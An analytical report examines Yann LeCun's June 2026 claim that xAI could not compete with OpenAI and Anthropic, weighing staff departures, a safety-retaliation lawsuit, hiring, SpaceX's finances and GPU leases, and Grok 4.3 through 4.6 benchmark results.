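LeCun gave no examples of Musk's bad behavior, but two former employees who had left before the February reorganization did. They spoke anonymously to Field (2026) for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, an article in The Verge. One said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." The other said that leaders disagreed about which features to build, that their infighting sometimes delayed the work, and that many decisions about what to release took place in a company-wide group chat on X that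 included Musk.

Both also said that xAI was copying its rivals. The first felt that the company worked fast but never made a large advance over what OpenAI or Anthropic had already released. The second complained that it would only try things others had already done. Copying affects hiring as well as Grok, because an ambitious researcher has less reason to join a laboratory that repeats what others did last year, even if its owner behaves well.

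The public farewells were much warmer. Gao called his time there "truly rewarding", and Ma wrote that there was nobody on the planet he trusted more to reach the Moon and beyond. Neither kind of testimony is very reliable. People who sign their names may want a reference or an investor, and the two who spoke to Field may have agreed to talk because they were angry. But those two agree on specific points, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible.

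Kazemi criticized xAI under his own name, and his reasons had only partly to do with Musk. Newser reports that he told NBC he had worked 12-hour days, that the big AI laboratories were all "building the exact same thing", and that a small company could grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". His complaint about laboratories building the same thing applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as much as to xAI. It is also close to LeCun's view of the industry, though LeCun would presumably disagree with Kazemi about what to build.

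Field points out that the merger reportedly gave xAI's shareholders $250 billion in new SpaceX shares, which made it easier for employees with a stake to leave and try their own ideas. At least three of the people who announced their exits in February planned to start something with other former xAI engineers, and people in that position might have left even a well-run company.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

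On 9 June 2026, nine days before LeCun's interview, Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 because he kept warning that the company was neglecting Grok's safety. According to his complaint, he joined in 2024, rose to a leadership post within months, and was fired just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, summarizes the complaint.

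Kim says he told the company that its neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, which could range from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He probably referred to unlawful acts deliberately, since California protects employees who raise concerns about illegal or unsafe practices. Kim is suing under state law for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He wants compensation, punitive damages and a court declaration that the two companies broke that law, according to Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*.

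Most of Kim's accusations are against Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba ignored this, put speed ahead of safety, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed and then fired him. If this is true, one of the co-founders whose treatment LeCun complained about had himself treated an employee badly, against Musk's wishes.

Field's sources describe Musk differently. One said that xAI had let its safety team go and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". The other said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Both accounts could be partly true, since Musk may have approved of safety testing in principle and disliked its results. Kim may also have a tactical reason to separate the two men, because it helps his case if Ba was breaking the company's own rules.

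No court had tested any of these allegations by the time LeCun spoke (eWeek, *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims*, 2026). Neither company immediately answered reporters' questions about the suit, and the coverage that week includes no response from Ba. Kim filed the suit three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would do the company the most harm. He had also just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as a grievance.

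His account may still be true. Some months after he left, Grok caused a worldwide scandal when large numbers of people used it to undress others in photographs, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports. The scandal makes it more plausible that somebody inside xAI had reason to worry, but it doesn't show why Ba fired Kim, which the court would have to decide.

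Even if Kim won, his case would only partly support LeCun's judgment. It would show that xAI had punished an employee for raising safety concerns, which would surely make some researchers hesitate to join. But Ba had left by then, and a candidate who believed Kim's complaint might think the worst offender was gone.

### The people Musk hired

The best-known hires of the spring were Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who came from Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. They had good reasons to stay, since investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, the market for coding tools was growing fast. Their move is evidence against LeCun, at least for engineers who build products.

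The hires from Cursor are a weaker answer to LeCun's point about the frontier. Cursor is known for a program for writing code, and the reports of their move don't say that Milich or Ginsberg had led the pretraining of a frontier model. They could help replace Dai and Zhang on the coding effort, but replacing Kroiss in pretraining or Wu in reasoning is a different job, and no report from those months names an outside researcher who took over either. SpaceX later bought Cursor, which suggests that hiring two of its engineers had not been enough.

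Musk drew xAI's managers mainly from his own companies. By early May, Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX, was in charge of xAI, and the people who reviewed its staff in March had come from SpaceX and Tesla. These transfers don't show whether Musk can attract outsiders, because these people already worked for him. The appointments may also have been sensible, since xAI's former staff complained of infighting and confused priorities, problems that an experienced manager from outside AI might well reduce. But xAI still needs people who know how to train the next Grok.

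Musk was also looking for researchers among people xAI had already turned down. He said in March that he and a colleague were going back through old applications, and he apologized to the many talented people whom the company had refused a job or even an interview. He may have been desperate, but the search also fits his belief that the first team had built xAI badly, since a badly run company would reject some good applicants. The old applications don't show how many of those people still wanted to work there.

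Musk wrote publicly in February that xAI was "hiring aggressively" and invited people to join "if the idea of mass drivers on the Moon appeals to you". (A mass driver is a kind of electric catapult for launching cargo.) This pitch probably works better on people who love rockets than on specialists in language models, who have several other employers to choose from.

xAI had certainly been able to hire such specialists before. In August 2025, Wayt, in *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, counted at least 40 people who had come from Google since the company began, including at least 19 researchers and engineers who had joined that year. (He also dates Szegedy's exit to May 2025, where other accounts have February.) The company also hired two researchers from Nvidia, Zeeshan Patel and Ethan He, to build world models for games and robots, according to Sacra. AMI Labs works on world models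 too, so on this subject at least LeCun and Musk want the same people.

Wayt's figures are hard to reconcile with the view that Musk's reputation alone keeps researchers away. Researchers came from Google in 2025, when Musk was already famous as a hard employer and a year after LeCun had mocked him for it. But LeCun's June 2026 claim was about the effect of what Musk had done to the founding team, and most of that happened after Wayt's count. Only hires from February 2026 or later could refute the claim, and Milich and Ginsberg are the only outsiders the reports name.

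Two named hires in four months is few compared with more than 50 departures, but the comparison is unfair to xAI because people who leave a famous company often post about it, new employees tend to start quietly, and reporters were looking for an exodus. Still, Musk had good reason to announce a famous researcher before the share sale, and no such announcement appears in the coverage. LeCun was probably right that xAI was struggling to hire top researchers. Nobody had shown that Musk's conduct was the reason, and the complaint that xAI only followed its rivals could explain the difficulty equally well.

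### Pay and shares

xAI had one advantage that grew just as LeCun was speaking. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it pays people with "a heavy emphasis on equity compensation", meaning shares in the company. It lets employees take part of their pay as shares and runs a plan through which they can buy more at a discount. After the public sale in June, those shares had a market price that a candidate could look up.

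More than 4,400 current and former SpaceX staff became millionaires on paper when the company listed, and about 400 held shares worth over $100 million, according to *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. These figures cover all of SpaceX, including welders and cooks, and many of these employees had waited ten or twenty years. A researcher who joined xAI that month would receive shares at the new price and gain only if the price kept rising.

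Stock awards may have done more to keep people at xAI than to attract them. 字母榜 names seven engineers who were still there and held awards, including Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao and Bill Yuchen Lin. SpaceX's executives receive many of their awards in stages over five or six years. If the engineers have similar terms, leaving early would cost them a lot of money. Once they are free to sell their shares, the money can make it easier to leave, as it may have for some of those who left to start companies.

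The reports contain no xAI salary offers to compare with those from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is hard to say how far money could make up for the company's drawbacks. But the shares were unusual in that their value depended on rockets and satellite internet as well as Grok, so even a researcher who agreed with LeCun about xAI might have been glad to own some.

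## How xAI compared with OpenAI and Anthropic when LeCun spoke

On 18 June 2026 the newest Grok on sale was Grok 4.3, which xAI had released seven weeks earlier. It was cheap and much better than the previous Grok, but well behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI also had far less revenue than either rival, but it had an enormous amount of computing power. SpaceX was about to earn more by renting that out than it earned from Grok and X together.

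### The models

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, puts them through the same set of tests and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. It brought out a new version, v4.1, on 16 June, two days before LeCun's interview. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the parts these weights:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Carry out professional office work as an agent | 20% |
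| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do software tasks through a computer's command line | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Serve a bank's customers, using software tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts | 8% |
| SciCode | Write programs for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reason about long documents | 6% |
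| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid making up an answer | 4% |

Half of the score comes from GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and the banking test, in which the model works as an agent. For GDPval-AA, AI judges compare different models' work on the same task, and the firm converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In the new version, a rating of 1000 represents human performance, and a model rated 400 points above another should win about ten comparisons for each one it loses.

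Grok 4.3 scored 38 on v4.1, a figure that can be derived from either of two Artificial Analysis articles. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) puts Grok 4.5, released in July, 16 points above Grok 4.3. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) puts Grok 4.6 at 61, 23 points above Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis updated its graders on 6 August, between the two articles, and scores rose slightly, though evidently not enough to change Grok 4.3's rounded score.

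The three models ahead of Grok 4.5 in July were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic had released all three before LeCun spoke. Each must have scored at least 54, so Grok 4.3 was at least 16 points behind each of them.

| Measure | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, older v4.0 | 53 | About 60 | 60 to 65 | 64.9 |
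| Intelligence Index, v4.1 | 38 | 54 or more | 54 or more | 62 (after the August update) |
| GDPval-AA, first version | 1500 | 1776 | — | 1932 |
| GDPval-AA v2, 16 June | — | 1531 | 1638 | 1818 |

Fable 5 was the best model of the three, but it may not be the right comparison for that week. Anthropic launched it on 9 June, and a week later Artificial Analysis noted that it was "not currently available for use". The best Claude model customers could count on was therefore Opus 4.8, so the smaller gap of 16 points or more is safer to quote.

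The gap had looked smaller in the spring. Grok 4.3 scored 53 on the older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). In June Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on the same version and put GPT-5.5 about 5 points lower, so Grok trailed GPT-5.5 by only about 7 points. With the change to v4.1, Grok's score fell 15 points and GPT-5.5's fell no more than about 6, probably because v4.1 drops two tests on which Grok 4.3 had done very well. It had scored 98 percent on a customer-service test set in a telecom company and 81 percent on a test of following instructions. The banking test that replaced the telecom one was much harder, and GPT-5.5 scored only 31 percent on it in July. The newer version is probably the fairer guide, because a test on which models score 98 percent can't distinguish good models from very good ones.

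On agent work alone, Grok 4.3 was rated 1500, which was 276 points behind GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis calculates that it would win about 17 percent of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis reported in June that Fable 5 scored 1932 on the same version of the test, and by the same formula Grok 4.3 would beat it about 8 percent of the time. But Grok was improving quickly, gaining 321 points in one release from the previous model's 1179. xAI released Grok 4.3 a month after the last co-founder left, and some of the work must have begun before then, so the old and new teams share the credit.

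The index leaves out some things that Grok was good at. It doesn't account for price, and Artificial Analysis considered Grok 4.3 one of the cheaper models at its level. It doesn't cover images, video, speech, or Grok's direct access to current posts on X. It also omits most aspects of safety, though including them would probably not have helped xAI after the scandal over sexualized images. And it covers only finished models, while xAI was still training Grok 5.

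SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its share prospectus dated 3 June, that Grok had reached "frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning" within two years of the first Grok's release in November 2023. Its evidence was a score on GPQA, which counts for 6 percent of the index. The claim may well be true, but it concerns one kind of question and an earlier date. LeCun was right that Grok was not at the frontier in June 2026, but the rate at which it was improving should have made him less sure of his answer on whether it could get there.

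### What the company conceded

Musk had said in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to The Next Web. His mid-2026 deadline for catching up had nearly arrived when LeCun gave his interview. The Next Web wrote that Musk's admission appeared to vindicate the founders who had left. But Dai, Zhang and Kroiss had worked on the coding effort, so a failed coding product reflects on them as well as on Musk.

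Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president, was more critical in a memo to staff the following month. He wrote that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. He also called the training performance of its computers "embarrassingly low" and promised a large improvement within two months. The test scores support his assessment. A new manager has some reason to describe what he inherited as bad, because he will then get credit for any later progress, but Nicolls was writing to people who knew the facts, shortly before a share sale that a leak could only hurt.

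The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Their "Model Flops Utilization", the useful calculation they did as a share of their theoretical maximum, was about 11 percent, according to a person who saw the data in an internal memo. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and even the biggest AI companies have trouble with this. But at 11 percent, xAI could have doubled its effective computing power for training by improving its software, without buying more chips.

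That is a problem for strong engineers to solve, and Nicolls's memo shows that xAI had found some. Devendra Chaplot, a former researcher at Facebook and Thinking Machines, had joined in March, while the founders were leaving, and took over pretraining, which Kroiss had led. Beibin Li, formerly of Microsoft and Meta, took charge of post-training for Grok Code. Xuhui Jia, who had worked at Google DeepMind, became one of two heads of image and video training. Business Insider doesn't say when Li and Jia arrived, but Chaplot's hiring shows that the two engineers from Cursor were not the only people Musk attracted that spring, which weakens LeCun's claim about hiring.

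SpaceX was also willing to pay heavily to catch up in coding, which suggests it was not satisfied with its own coding tools. In April it agreed to give Cursor computing power and work with it on improving Grok. It also obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, about twice what investors had valued it at in November. If SpaceX chose not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees.

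### What SpaceX told investors about its staff

The prospectus partly confirms what LeCun said about recruitment. SpaceX wrote that a tight labor market "has adversely impacted our ability to recruit qualified personnel", particularly in its AI segment, and that continued turnover might hurt morale there. The remark about recruiting describes a difficulty SpaceX had already had, not just one of the possible problems that companies list in this part of a prospectus to protect themselves if shareholders sue. SpaceX blamed the labor market for the difficulty, while LeCun blamed Musk. Because the market was also tight for OpenAI and Anthropic, it can't explain by itself why xAI would do worse than they did.

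Musk was the person SpaceX worried most about losing. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX called him the "driving force" behind its growth and warned that his other companies compete for his attention, yet it has no insurance that would pay out if it lost him.

The prospectus did not mention that xAI's co-founders had left. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, complained about this to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 16 June. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) summarizes its letter. The group thought SpaceX should also have told investors about Musk's statement that he was rebuilding xAI. It asked why SpaceX had not discussed an impairment test, in which a company checks whether an asset is still worth the value recorded in its accounts.

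SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned people against buying them, so it was hardly neutral. Its complaint about disclosure is reasonable, since eight co-founders had left in under three months and an investor in an AI company would want to know. Its point about impairment is weaker, because SpaceX treated the purchase as a merger between companies under common control. SpaceX's total assets on 31 March were $102 billion, so its accounts can't value xAI at the $250 billion purchase price, and there was much less to write down than that figure suggests.

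### Users and revenue

As of 31 March, about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features, out of some 550 million who used Grok or X. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* compares this with OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Comparing monthly with weekly users favors Grok, because a service has at least as many users in a month as in a week. ChatGPT therefore had at least seven times as many users, and probably more. Some of Grok's 117 million may also have been X users who used the Grok features there without choosing Grok over another chatbot.

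Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so revenue is a better basis for comparison. SpaceX's AI segment took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, including all of X's advertising revenue. That was about a third less than Twitter alone took in during the quarter before Musk bought it, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Anthropic reportedly expected $10.9 billion in the second quarter, about 13 times the AI segment's revenue (*xAI burned $6.4B last year*, 2026). The quarters are different and Anthropic was growing extremely fast, but adjusting for that would not close the gap. OpenAI's revenue had passed a rate of $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, or about $5 billion a quarter, six times the AI segment's figure.

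It is unclear how much of the $818 million came from Grok. The segment's revenue rose from $2.62 billion in 2024 to $3.20 billion in 2025. Subscriptions to X and Grok accounted for $365 million of the increase, advertising for $116 million and data licensing for $88 million. Some of those subscribers, however, wanted X and didn't care about Grok. SpaceX also told investors that it had "a limited number of customers" for its AI products compared with some competitors, which is consistent with reports that businesses had been slow to adopt Grok.

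### Losses, spending and the June listing

The AI segment's results show how much more it was spending than earning:

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.20 billion | $0.82 billion |
| Operating loss | $6.36 billion | $2.47 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.73 billion | $7.72 billion |

Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets, in this case mostly data centers and chips, so it enters the operating loss only gradually, as depreciation. SpaceX also publishes a measure of the AI segment's results that leaves out depreciation and some other costs. By that measure, the segment lost $609 million in the first quarter. Its revenue covered only about 57 percent of the remaining costs, so Grok and X contributed nothing toward the data centers. The segment accounted for about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending that quarter. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet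 business, made an operating profit of $1.19 billion, which covered less than half of the AI segment's operating loss.

LeCun said that all the companies selling language models were losing money. Anthropic reportedly expected its first operating profit in the quarter when he spoke, which would make it an exception. If it made that profit, selling language models was not inherently unprofitable, and xAI's losses had more to do with having too few customers for the machines it had bought.

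SpaceX could afford them for some time. It listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June, six days before the interview, and raised $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each. That would pay for more than two years of capital spending on AI at the first quarter's rate. But SpaceX has other uses for the money, including its Starship rocket, and it owed $29 billion at the end of March. Musk kept about 82 percent of the votes, so other shareholders could not make him stop spending on Grok.

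### The leases

In May and June 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent a large part of its computing power to Anthropic and Google.

| Customer | GPUs | Full fee per month | Fee per GPU per month | Full fee payable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | About $3,850 | July 2026 to May 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 | $920 million | About $8,360 | October 2026 to June 2029 |

Both customers pay a reduced fee while SpaceX brings the chips into service. After the first three months, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. Google can pull out of its contract if SpaceX has not supplied the promised number of GPUs by 30 September, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. The Next Web reports that Google described the arrangement as bridge capacity to meet demand for its own business AI product, which suggests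 that Google may leave once it no longer needs the extra capacity.

Google is paying more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, most likely because it gets newer chips, since much of Anthropic's capacity is in the older Colossus 1. Google may also have been in more of a hurry.

The Next Web compares Google's $920 million a month with the AI segment's $2.5 billion first-quarter loss. Google was paying nothing in that quarter and will not pay the full fee until October. Three months of the full fee come to $2.76 billion, which is more than the loss, but SpaceX must pay for electricity, cooling, repairs and staff out of that revenue. If any of the rented chips were already running in March, their depreciation is part of the $2.5 billion loss, so most of the rent from them will reduce it. Any chips SpaceX has yet to install will add new depreciation.

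Anthropic's fee is larger, at $3.75 billion a quarter. Together the two contracts would bring in about $6.5 billion a quarter from October, roughly eight times what the whole AI segment earned in the first quarter. That is still less than the $7.7 billion the segment spent on new equipment that quarter, so the leases would not cover the full cost for SpaceX to keep building at the same rate.

LeCun took the renting as a sign of weakness, and there is good evidence for his reading. The first lease covered all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the site contains different types of chip and was unsuitable for training Grok. In training, thousands of chips have to work in sync, so the slow ones delay the rest. This is less of a problem when running a finished model for customers,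 which is how Anthropic uses Colossus 1. But xAI also has to run Grok for its own customers, and if Grok had been anywhere near as popular as ChatGPT, xAI would have needed those chips itself.

SpaceX denies giving up anything Grok needed. It told investors that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models as well as for Anthropic, and that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The claim about capacity is hard to check. The two leases cover about 435,000 GPUs, and xAI had around 500,000 in the spring, which would leave it with 65,000. But SpaceX was adding chips quickly, and Google's full allotment was not due until the end of September, so xAI probably had many more than that available. SpaceX can also take capacity back by giving notice.

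The other reading is that renting out computers is simply a good business. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* bases this case on an early draft of the prospectus, in which SpaceX said the first parts of Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, about a quarter of the usual figure. Morningstar concludes from this and Anthropic's fee that SpaceX would recover its spending on AI infrastructure in less than a month.

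That is far too optimistic. The 3 June prospectus describes the savings at Colossus 2 as savings on data center construction, so the $2.7 million almost certainly excludes the chips, which cost much more than the buildings. The AI segment's capital spending from 2023 to March 2026 was $26.5 billion. Anthropic's full fee would take 21 months to match that, and the two fees together would take about a year, not counting running costs or equipment that SpaceX had yet to buy. This estimate is rough, but payback in a year or two is much more believable than in a month, and it would still be an excellent return on a data center.

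The same figures help test LeCun's remark that renting is the "only" way Musk can recoup the cost. At its first-quarter level, the AI segment's revenue would take eight years to reach $26.5 billion. Even if Grok and X cost nothing to run, the chips would be obsolete long before then. Without a very large increase in Grok's sales, LeCun was right that Musk needed tenants. But he made renting sound like a last resort, when two of the best-informed buyers in the industry had agreed to pay SpaceX $26 billion a year. The leases are strong evidence both that Grok had too few customers to pay for Colossus and that building Colossus was not a waste of money.

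xAI's rivals largely determine how long this income lasts. The Anthropic contract would be worth about $44 billion if it ran to May 2029 at the full fee, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice and would have good reason to if it found cheaper chips elsewhere.

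## What happened at xAI from July to December 2026

LeCun set no date for his forecast that xAI could not compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can be tested against any later month. The forecast looked wrong in August 2026, when xAI's newest model scored as high as OpenAI's best on the Intelligence Index. By December, xAI had probably fallen behind. Between August and December, SpaceX paid $60 billion for a company with a strong coding team, and SpaceX's AI segment began to earn substantial amounts of money, much of it from renting out computers.

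### Grok 4.5

Ten days after the interview, Musk announced that SpaceX and Tesla were privately testing Grok 4.5. He wrote that early tests showed performance "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", Anthropic's line of large models (IANS, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). By the time xAI released the model on 8 July, he was claiming a little less, calling it "Opus-class" and then "roughly comparable" with Opus 4.7 (Wheatley, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.8, so Musk was claiming to have matched its previous version. Grok 4.5's fourth place on the Intelligence Index, just behind Opus 4.8 and two others, supported his claim.

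xAI promoted the model mainly on cost. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and count both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. xAI said that Grok 4.5 used tokens twice as efficiently as its rivals and could do the same work for about half the money. Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, sounded surprised that SpaceX's AI unit was releasing products of value to businesses, the customers Grok had mostly lacked.

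The day after the launch, Musk said he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic. Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, quotes him as saying that "no company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable". (Mythos is a restricted Anthropic model of the same class as Fable 5.) Anthropic was by then his biggest computing customer, so he had a reason to be gracious. But he probably meant it, since the test scores supported his claim and praising a competitor was unhelpful in the week of his own launch.

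### Grok 4.6 and the 23-point gain

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models.

| Model | Intelligence Index | GDPval-AA v2 | Price per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | Above 1753 | $5 / $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 1741 | — |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | 1753 | $2 / $6 |
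| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 1728 | $5 / $30 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | — | — |
| Grok 4.5 | 56 | — | $2 / $6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 38 | — | — |

Grok 4.3, the model on sale when LeCun spoke, was 24 points behind Fable 5 on this scale. Grok 4.6 closed 23 of those points in less than two months, although Anthropic had meanwhile raised the top score by one point with Opus 5. Grok 4.3 had ranked 17th on the index in May, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026).

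A gain of 23 points is far too large to be an accident of testing, but the order of the top five models could be. When Artificial Analysis updated its graders in early August, Grok 4.5's score rose from 54 to 56 without any change to the model, and Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 were also only two points apart. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was one point behind Grok 4.6, so reaching the frontier that August did not set xAI far apart from its competitors.

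Grok 4.6 was strongest at agent work, which makes up half of the index. It scored 50.7 percent on the banking test, behind only the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 percent in July. Musk had admitted in March that xAI was behind in coding, but Grok 4.6 scored 88.4 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of software tasks, about the same as the other leading models.

On GDPval-AA, the test of office work, its rating was 12 points above Fable 5's. By the Elo formula that means winning about 52 percent of their comparisons, and Artificial Analysis treats the two as tied. (Fable 5 had a rating of 1818 in June. Elo ratings are relative, so they can move when stronger opponents arrive, and ratings from different months aren't comparable.)

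Grok 4.6 was also cheap to run. On a private Artificial Analysis test of long office projects, Claude Opus 5 did better work, but Grok took about 53 turns to Opus's 103 and read a quarter as many tokens. Each of those tokens also cost 40 percent as much, so a customer would pay about a tenth as much for input at list prices. However, xAI raised the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed, from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens. Agents constantly reread the same material, so the claim that Grok 4.6 cost no more than its predecessor isn't quite right for customers running agents, whom the model suited best.

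Musk called the model "objectively" number one. *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI* (Terzo, 2026) describes this as a claim to be first in each of intelligence, speed and cost, which would be false for intelligence. 第一财经 understood him to mean all three taken together. That claim is easier to defend, because Artificial Analysis found no model that was both better and cheaper per task. But whether Grok ranks first overall depends on how much a customer cares about price, so the ranking is not objective.

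Grok was weaker at questions that a model answers by reasoning without tools. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that xAI published a comparison with Fable 5 on nine further tests, of which Grok won three. One of the three was the test of long office projects, and the other two covered tasks from a range of industries. Companies usually choose comparisons that favor them, so this result is believable, and it suggests that Fable 5 was still the better model over a wider range of work.

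It is less certain that other independent evaluators agreed with the index, because most of the figures quoted at the launch came from Artificial Analysis or xAI. The index gives half its weight to agent work, so it favors models that are good at it. A different mix of tests might have put Grok a few places lower, but hardly as low as it was in June.

When asked whether he thought xAI could compete at the frontier, LeCun said "No, I don't." Eight weeks later that answer was wrong, at least about what the models could do. A high score in August is weak evidence of whether xAI could win customers.

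### Who built the new models

LeCun's argument holds only if the founders' departure hurt the models. The new Groks make that harder to believe, but less so if much of the founders' work went into them.

Grok 4.5 had brought 18 of the 23 points. xAI built that model on V9, a foundation model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Musk first disclosed V9 in late May, and it seems to have finished training by then. Kroiss had run pretraining until about 25 March, two months earlier. Preparing for a run of that size usually takes months, because engineers have to collect and clean the data, choose a design and test it on smaller models. Some of this work probably happened while Kroiss, Dai and Zhang were still at the company.

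That is only an inference from dates. Musk thanked the teams that developed Grok 4.5, but he had said in March that the first team built the company badly, so he was unlikely to single out its members for credit. Their successors may also have discarded the existing work and started again. Two months would be very fast for that, though Musk said he was rebuilding from the foundations.

The new staff deserve more credit for Grok 4.6, which came out four and a half months after the last co-founder left. According to SiliconANGLE, they trained it for longer than Grok 4.5, using engineering data and AI-generated examples meant to improve its reasoning. They then refined it on sample questions and answers, with help from Grok 4.5, and finished with reinforcement learning. The result was a gain of five points over Grok 4.5 in five weeks. Other laboratories use much the same methods, and a capable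 team could carry them out without a famous scientist in charge.

Computing power must have mattered too. V9 is three times the size of the model that was running Grok on X, IANS reports, and a larger model needs more calculation for every token it learns from. Nicolls had also promised in the spring to get much more useful work out of xAI's chips. If he succeeded, the new models would have benefited, but that effect can't be isolated from their scores. The scores do show that renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic had not left xAI short of computers for training. SpaceX had told investors that it had enough for both, and that claim looks more credible after August than it did in June.

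Most outsiders attributed Grok's progress to Cursor, which makes coding tools. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the first model xAI trained with Cursor, and Musk said that xAI had added Cursor's data in "supplemental training". The model's good results on software tasks fit this account. 第一财经 reports that people in the industry connected Grok's progress with SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, but the purchase closed a few days after Grok 4.6 came out. If Cursor made the difference, it did so through the partnership the two companies had begun in April.

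The partnership can't explain all of the improvement. Grok 4.3, released only days after the partnership began, had already made a large advance in office work. Grok 4.6 did especially well at serving a bank's customers, which is not a coding task. The most likely explanation is that the larger foundation model accounts for most of the improvement, that the founders started preparing it and their successors finished it, and that Cursor's data then made it better at programming. Grok 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that xAI could manage without its founders. Grok 4.6 is better evidence, but a frontier model that the new staff had planned from the beginning would be much more convincing.

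### The purchase of Cursor

SpaceX announced in June that it would use its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and closed the deal around 15 August. The price was more than twice what SpaceX's AI segment had spent on data centers and chips from 2023 to March 2026. Because SpaceX would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had walked away, buying Cursor cost about $50 billion more than not buying it. That is still far above investors' valuation of Cursor the previous November.

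Musk explained the purchase to Cursor's staff at a meeting around the time the deal closed. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes The Information's report of the meeting, which was based on the accounts of five unnamed insiders. Within days of publicly calling Grok 4.6 objectively the best, Musk told the staff that Tesla and SpaceX were "dominant" in their markets while xAI had "fallen behind". He said that Grok badly needed to catch up with the market leader and that his new employees were his way of doing it. He also praised Anthropic.

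Musk could have believed both. Grok 4.6 had nearly caught up on tests, while programmers still preferred its rivals' tools. Pearl recalls a Bloomberg report from April that xAI's own staff often used Claude to write code. It's also normal for an owner to be cheerful with customers and alarming with employees. The meeting is therefore decent evidence that Musk thought xAI was losing in the market for coding tools, but it isn't a reason to discount the August scores.

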